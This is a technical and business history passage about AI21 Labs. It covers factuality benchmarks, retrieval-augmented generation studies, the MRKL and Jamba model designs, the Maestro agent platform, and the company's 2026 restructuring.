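A model can lower its perplexity by getting better at predicting punctuation, grammar or style, without becoming more accurate about facts. In July 2023, Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues at AI21 introduced FACTOR, a more direct test of factuality, in *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models*. It measures whether a model assigns a higher probability to a true sentence than to similar false ones.

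To build the test, the researchers took one sentence from each document in a collection, together with all the text before it. They had InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, plan and make small edits to make the sentence false. For example, from a sentence about a judge becoming Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu in 1985, it produced one version with the year 1987 and another in which he declined the post. Other edits swapped people, changed a pronoun so that it referred to the wrong person, or reversed the order of events. One program discarded edits that didn't contradict the original and another discarded clumsy ones, leaving three false versions of each true sentence.

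The model receives the preceding text and calculates the probability of each of the four versions. The score for version *c* after text *t* is log *p*(*c* | *t*) / |*c*|, where |*c*| is the length of *c* in tokens. Dividing by length keeps longer sentences from being at a disadvantage. The model is correct if the true version scores highest, and guessing would give 25%. The best model tested reached 58.0% on Wikipedia, 68.1% on news and 55.9% on expert answers in fields such as medicine and law.

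The researchers checked samples by hand and found that about 98% of the versions meant to be false were false. However, 13% of those from Wikipedia and news contradicted themselves, so a model could reject some of them without knowing the facts.

Every GPT-Neo and OPT model tested improved on the Wikipedia version of FACTOR with In-Context RALM, this time at a stride of 8. The relative gains were smaller than the perplexity gains Ram and colleagues had reported. Percentages on two different scales are hard to compare, but the smaller gains fit the suspicion that part of the perplexity gain has little to do with facts.

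Perplexity and FACTOR usually ranked models in a similar order. However, GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, had a slightly better perplexity on Wikipedia than the 66-billion-parameter OPT (7.4 versus 7.6) but a lower FACTOR score (53.5% versus 57.7%). To see which measure better reflected factual accuracy, the researchers had both models continue Wikipedia texts from just before a fact and judged the results by hand. Over half of the continuations didn't address the fact. Among those that did, OPT was right 38.8% of the time and GPT-J 24.8%, the same order as their FACTOR scores.

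This comparison involved only two models, and neither used retrieval. AI21 showed that retrieval raises FACTOR scores and that a higher FACTOR score can go with more accurate writing, but it did not directly check whether retrieval makes models write more accurately. That check matters because the search queries in both the perplexity and FACTOR tests come from text that people wrote. When a model writes freely, the queries come from its own output, so an early mistake could lead the retriever to the wrong passages.

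### Passages that mislead

In-Context RALM always puts a passage in the prompt, even when the search finds nothing useful. Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues, including Ori Ram, studied the effects of this in *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (2023). They gave Llama-2-13B the top Google result for each question, a low-ranked result, or a passage retrieved for a different question. In one example, the model correctly named the actor who plays Jason on the television series *General Hospital*, but answered incorrectly after reading a passage about an actor called Jason who played someone else.

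Their prompts contained a few worked examples, and the form of these mattered a great deal. The table gives exact match on Natural Questions, where the model scored 29.6 without any passages:

| Passage supplied | Examples without passages | Examples with relevant passages | The same, with a filter | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top result | 41.0 | 39.0 | 36.4 | 45.7 |
| Low-ranked result | 30.2 | 25.6 | 29.4 | 37.9 |
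| Unrelated passage | 28.2 | 17.2 | 29.4 | 33.8 |

An unrelated passage did little harm when the examples in the prompt contained no passages. When every example came with a relevant passage, an unrelated one lowered the model's score to 17.2, apparently because the model had learned to rely on whatever it was given. On StrategyQA, whose questions require several unstated steps of reasoning, even the top retrieved passage lowered accuracy from 65.6 to 62.1 when the examples contained no passages.

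The filter in the table leaves the main model unchanged. A second, smaller model judges whether the passage supports the answer, and if it doesn't, the system uses the answer the main model gives without a passage. This prevents most of the damage but also rejects many useful passages. On 2WikiMQA, whose questions combine facts from several articles, retrieval raised the score from 32.0 to 56.0, and adding the filter lowered it to 39.9.

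Fine-tuning worked better. Yoran and colleagues trained the model on 1,000 questions paired with a mix of relevant, low-ranked and unrelated passages. It then scored 33.8 with unrelated passages, almost the same as the 34.1 of a model fine-tuned and tested without any passages. With good passages, it scored higher than any version of the unmodified Llama-2-70B, whose best result was 42.4. This is a problem for AI21's approach because the most effective remedy changed the model's weights, although it needed little training.

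### Gains from repeated wording

Some of the improvement in perplexity may come from copying phrases that occur in both the passage and the test text. Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers*, rebuilt a small version of RETRO to investigate this. They grouped the test tokens by the length of the word sequence they shared with the retrieved passages. Almost all the improvement came from tokens that also appeared in the passages. Predictions of the other tokens got slightly worse overall.

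In a follow-up, *Surface-Based Retrieval Reduces Perplexity of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, Doostmohammadi, Norlund and colleagues (2023) replaced RETRO's neural retriever with BM25, which matches text by shared words. Although the model had been trained with the neural retriever, its perplexity was lower with BM25 (8.95) than with the neural retriever (10.87) or without retrieval (14.00). AI21's preference for BM25 may have the same cause.

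Grounding is meant to make a model copy facts, such as dates, from a source. But perplexity also improves when the model copies a stock phrase, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from facts. Both studies tested RETRO, and AI21 published no similar breakdown for its own method. This objection applies less to the question-answering results, because repeating a phrase from the passage doesn't raise the score unless the phrase is the answer.

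### Whether the answer follows the source

Ram and colleagues suggested that retrieval would also let readers trace a text to its sources. Tracing is simple when a system answers one question from two passages, but harder when the passage changes every four tokens, since a 100-token paragraph could then draw on 25 different passages. The method also doesn't force the model to use the passages it is given. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a system can retrieve perfect evidence and fail to use it, or retrieve irrelevant documents and still guess correctly.

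Researchers now measure this property, which they call faithfulness. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compared several ways of choosing passages for medical questions. All of them scored between 0.893 and 0.902 out of 1 for faithfulness. A re-ranker scored highest, but the differences were not reliable. The study attributes the high scores to its prompt, which told the model to use only the retrieved passages and to point out when the evidence was insufficient.

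However, the same model scored 0.978 with no passages. The scoring software looked for claims that contradicted the passages, and without passages there was nothing to contradict. *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (2026), a study of questions about AI policy, used a stricter definition. It split each answer into claims and used a language model to estimate the percentage that followed from the retrieved text. An answer can't score well on this measure just by avoiding contradiction, but the result depends on the accuracy of the checking model, which in this study had only 7 billion parameters.

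A faithful answer can also be false, because the source may be wrong or out of date. *When Context Misleads* (2026) treats this as a trade-off between following the source and being correct. Its method, Intent-Guided Decoding, uses the purpose of the user's request to decide how much the model should rely on the user's prompt, the retrieved text or its own memory as it writes an answer.

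## 2023 to 2026: what reached AI21's products

Retrieval can give a model written facts, but it doesn't help the model multiply two nine-digit numbers. In May 2022, within weeks of its frozen-model paper, AI21 proposed leaving such work to ordinary software. *MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022) described a design that combines a language model with specialized modules. Jurassic-X, the company's first version of this design, was also the first product to use AI21's frozen-model ideas.

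### Jurassic-X: a language model with a calculator

A MRKL system (for Modular Reasoning, Knowledge and Language, pronounced "miracle") consists of a router and a set of modules called experts. Some experts are language models, and others are conventional programs such as a calculator, a currency converter or a database query. The router is a neural network that sends each request to the expert best suited to it. That expert's output goes either to the user or to another expert. If no expert fits, the request goes to a general language model.

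AI21 connects this design to its case against fine-tuning. Karpas and colleagues, including Yoav Levine, repeated the argument about the drawbacks of adding tasks to a fine-tuned model. In a MRKL system, each expert trains separately, so a new one can't damage the others.

The router still has to be retrained for each new expert, though, and might then start sending old requests to the wrong expert. Karpas and colleagues left routing for a separate discussion and tested the next step, in which the system passes the right numbers to a calculator. This is easy for "3 − 1" and harder for "I had a dozen balls and lost one".

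They used the frozen J1-Large with a trained prompt of only 10 vectors, or 40,960 trained numbers. The model identified the numbers and the operation, and the calculator did the arithmetic, so every wrong answer came from a mistake in reading the question. These are some of the results:

| Questions used in training | Questions used in testing | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Single-digit addition | Nine-digit addition | 100% |
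| Numbers written as words | Numbers written as digits | 98.7% |
| Numbers written as digits | Numbers written as words | 15.6% |
| One operation | Multiplication, then division | 100% |
| One operation | Addition, then multiplication | 1% |

After training on 40 single-digit sums, the system added numbers of up to nine digits without error. GPT-3, working without a calculator, got 25.5% of four-digit additions right and 9.3% of five-digit ones. Because a calculator did the system's arithmetic, the result shows that the model could copy long numbers correctly after training only on short ones.

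The system had more trouble with unfamiliar wording. It scored 1% on questions of the form "What is the sum of 2 and the product of 4 and 8?", which puts one operation inside another. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the system on about half of 29 types of two-operation question and tested it on the rest. Accuracy on questions like the one above rose to 41%, and accuracy on 22 of the 29 types exceeded 90%.

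The trained prompt was much more reliable than worked examples. It correctly answered 98% of nine-digit additions written in words, while the same model with 10 examples in its prompt and no training answered none correctly. This supports AI21's view that a small trained component can make a frozen model dependable at a narrow task. But all the questions came from a few dozen templates, and customers phrase their questions in many more ways.

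When the paper came out, a few partners were piloting Jurassic-X. CTech, the English-language technology site of the Israeli newspaper Calcalist, reported the launch of Jurassic-X on AI21 Studio, the company's developer platform.

### Jamba: a longer window built into the model

With parallel windows, AI21 had extended the input of existing models without retraining them. In March 2024 it instead introduced a new model designed for long inputs, described in *Jamba* (2024). Both projects addressed the same limitation, but the connection between them is an inference from their subject and the people involved. Nir Ratner, who led the work on parallel windows, and Dor Muhlgay, who led the work on FACTOR, both contributed to *Jamba-1.5* (2024), which presents two later models of the same design. So did 10 of the MRKL paper's 17 authors.

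Jamba combines attention layers with layers of a newer kind called Mamba. An attention layer needs more memory for its keys and values as the text gets longer. A Mamba layer instead keeps a running summary of fixed size, called the state, and updates it with each token. In simplified form, it computes

*h*ₜ = *A*ₜ*h*ₜ₋₁ + *B*ₜ*x*ₜ

*y*ₜ = *C*ₜ*h*ₜ

Here *x*ₜ is the vector for token *t*, *h*ₜ is the state after that token, and *y*ₜ is the layer's output. *A*ₜ controls how much of the old state the layer keeps, *B*ₜ how much of the new token it adds, and *C*ₜ what it reads out. All three depend on the current token, so an important word can change the state a great deal while a filler word barely affects it. The 200,000th token takes no more work to process than the 200th.

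However, a fixed-size summary must lose some detail, so a model that relied on Mamba layers alone could have difficulty reproducing an exact name or figure from much earlier in a document. Attention layers can still access the original token, which is a reason to keep some of them.

*From Divergence to Consensus* (2025), a study of language models as aids to group agreement, describes Jamba-Instruct, a version of Jamba with about 52 billion parameters. With 256,000 tokens of input, its stored keys and values take up 4 gigabytes of memory, compared with 32 for similar models, or about 16 kilobytes per token instead of 125. Keeping attention in only one layer out of eight would produce this eightfold reduction.

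This matters on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, which AI21 said was enough to run Jamba. If each parameter takes one byte, the weights fill 52 gigabytes and leave 28 for everything else, which is enough for a 4-gigabyte cache but not a 32-gigabyte one.

Jamba also uses a mixture of experts, which limits the computation per token by passing each token through only some of the network's parameters. The experts are parts of one model and are trained together, unlike the separate modules of a MRKL system.

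Jamba's window of 256,000 tokens is 125 times as long as J1-Large's. The frozen reader of 2022 could fit about 17 Wikipedia passages into its window, so at the same rate Jamba could fit about 2,100, or some 210,000 words. A customer with a few long reports could therefore put all of them in the prompt and would not need a retriever. The full Wikipedia collection of 21 million passages would still fill almost 10,000 such windows.

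Large collections still require a retriever, but with the longer window the retriever can be less precise. The right passage no longer has to rank among the top 17, because the model can read hundreds of candidates. However, reading them takes computation for every question, and a model can overlook a passage in its window. AI21's documentation lists retrieval-augmented generation among the uses of its long-context systems.

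With Jamba, AI21 also departed from the 2022 argument about fine-tuning. *Jamba-1.5* credits a team for "Pre- and Post-Training", so AI21 changed the weights of its later models through further training, as other developers did.

### Maestro: planning and checking work from outside the model

In 2025 AI21 launched Maestro, a system for building agents, which are programs that use language models to carry out multi-step tasks. According to Globes' *AI21 launches Maestro planning and orchestration system*, the new business looked more like selling software subscriptions than making models.

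A customer uploads files to a knowledge base, and Maestro searches them by meaning instead of by keyword. It can also search the web. According to AI21's product page, Maestro plans each task, gathers and analyses the material, and checks the result against the customer's requirements.

AI21 said at the launch that Maestro improved the accuracy of models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by up to 50% on complex tasks. That figure is the best case, so the typical gain may be much smaller. AI21 had no access to the weights of these models, which belong to OpenAI and Anthropic, so any improvement had to come from the system around them. This makes Maestro the closest of AI21's later products to the idea of improving a model from outside.

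The company then connected Maestro to more models built by others. In November 2025, AI21 (2025) announced access to the open models hosted by Together AI, a cloud company. In December, AI21 (2025) made Maestro available on customers' private Amazon networks, where it could use models from Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models. AI21 was still making its own models and had released a small one, Jamba Reasoning 3B, in October.

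The December announcement describes a system that coordinates several models, tools and data sources, a description that also fits MRKL. The link between the two is inferred from this resemblance. The router in the 2022 MRKL design chose where to send a request. Maestro goes further by planning a series of steps and checking the output. Like AI21's two-pass method, it uses extra computation at answer time, but across a whole task instead of a single question.

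### The change of business in 2026

AI21 found it hard to earn enough from models. It raised $200 million in 2023 at a valuation of $1.4 billion. According to headlines on CTech's *AI21 Labs* page, a $300 million funding round reported in May 2025 never closed, and by December Nvidia was in advanced talks to buy the company for $2–3 billion, mainly for its staff. Globes' *After raising $700m, AI21 Labs looks for exit* (2025) quoted sources who said the company was close to having to reconsider its future. The Nvidia deal fell through, and in April 2026 AI21 was discussing a sale to Nebius, a cloud computing company.

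Those talks also ended without a purchase. On May 18, 2026, AI21 announced that it would cut its staff from about 180 to 70 and stop selling standalone models, according to CTech's *AI21 cuts more than 60% of its workforce in major strategic overhaul*. AI21 explained in a statement quoted in Globes' *Shashua’s AI21 Labs laying off 60% of employees* that the models were important to its expertise but "not a sufficient source of income on their own". CTech reported that Jamba's development would halt, while Globes wrote that the remaining staff would keep improving the company's language-model algorithms.

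CTech's *After AI21 layoffs, Nebius emerges as home for remaining engineers* gives a fuller explanation. Industry estimates put AI21's annual revenue below $50 million for several years, while its rivals Mistral and Cohere reached annual rates of about $400 million and $200 million. AI21 had high running costs and had divided its efforts among several products, including Wordtune, a writing assistant it stopped developing in April 2025. People close to the company also said that it had recognized two years earlier that language models had limitations and that the market would move towards agents. These mostly commercial reasons don't bear on whether the research findings were correct.

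The company now concentrates on optimizing agents with Maestro. Setting up an agent means choosing models, tools, a strategy for using them and ways of checking the results. Choosing among five models for each of six steps already gives 15,625 possible combinations. According to AI21, Maestro learns to predict each configuration's cost and chance of success, then runs simulations to find the best one.

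Such predictions could save money. Suppose, for example, that a cheap configuration costs 1 cent per task and succeeds on 80% of tasks, while an expensive one costs 10 cents. Using the expensive one only after the cheap one fails would cost an average of 3 cents per task. Predicting the failures in advance would avoid the wasted attempts and lower the average to 2.8 cents. This saving depends on accurate predictions, and neither CTech nor Globes reports how accurate Maestro's are. AI21's two-pass experiments in 2022 had no way to tell which questions were worth the extra computation. Maestro's predictions could provide one, though this connection is also an inference.

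AI21 said it had signed contracts for Maestro worth tens of millions of dollars, including one with Nebius, which would build the system into its cloud services. CTech's sources said the Nebius deal was a payment of tens of millions of dollars for AI21's engineering team, and they expected much of the team to move to Nebius. AI21 denied that it had been sold. AI Engineer, which runs conferences for software developers, describes the deal as a technology licensing partnership.

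In July, CTech's *Amnon Shashua to leave AI21 after nine years* reported that Shashua intended to leave the company and its board. In Tal Shahaf's *Amnon Shashua* (2026), on the Israeli news site ynet, he said he had really left three or four years earlier and had only recently made it formal. He was still chairman in May, but he had co-founded another artificial intelligence company, AAI, in late 2023 and had stepped back from AI21's daily work.

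The two remaining founders, Yoav Shoham and Ori Goshen, discussed the crisis in November in Assaf Gilad's Globes interview *We Went Through Five Stages of Grief in an Hour* (2026). They talked about their mistakes, their parting from Shashua, which the newspaper called healthy, and a new product that Nvidia had welcomed. Globes counted four changes of business focus in the company's history.
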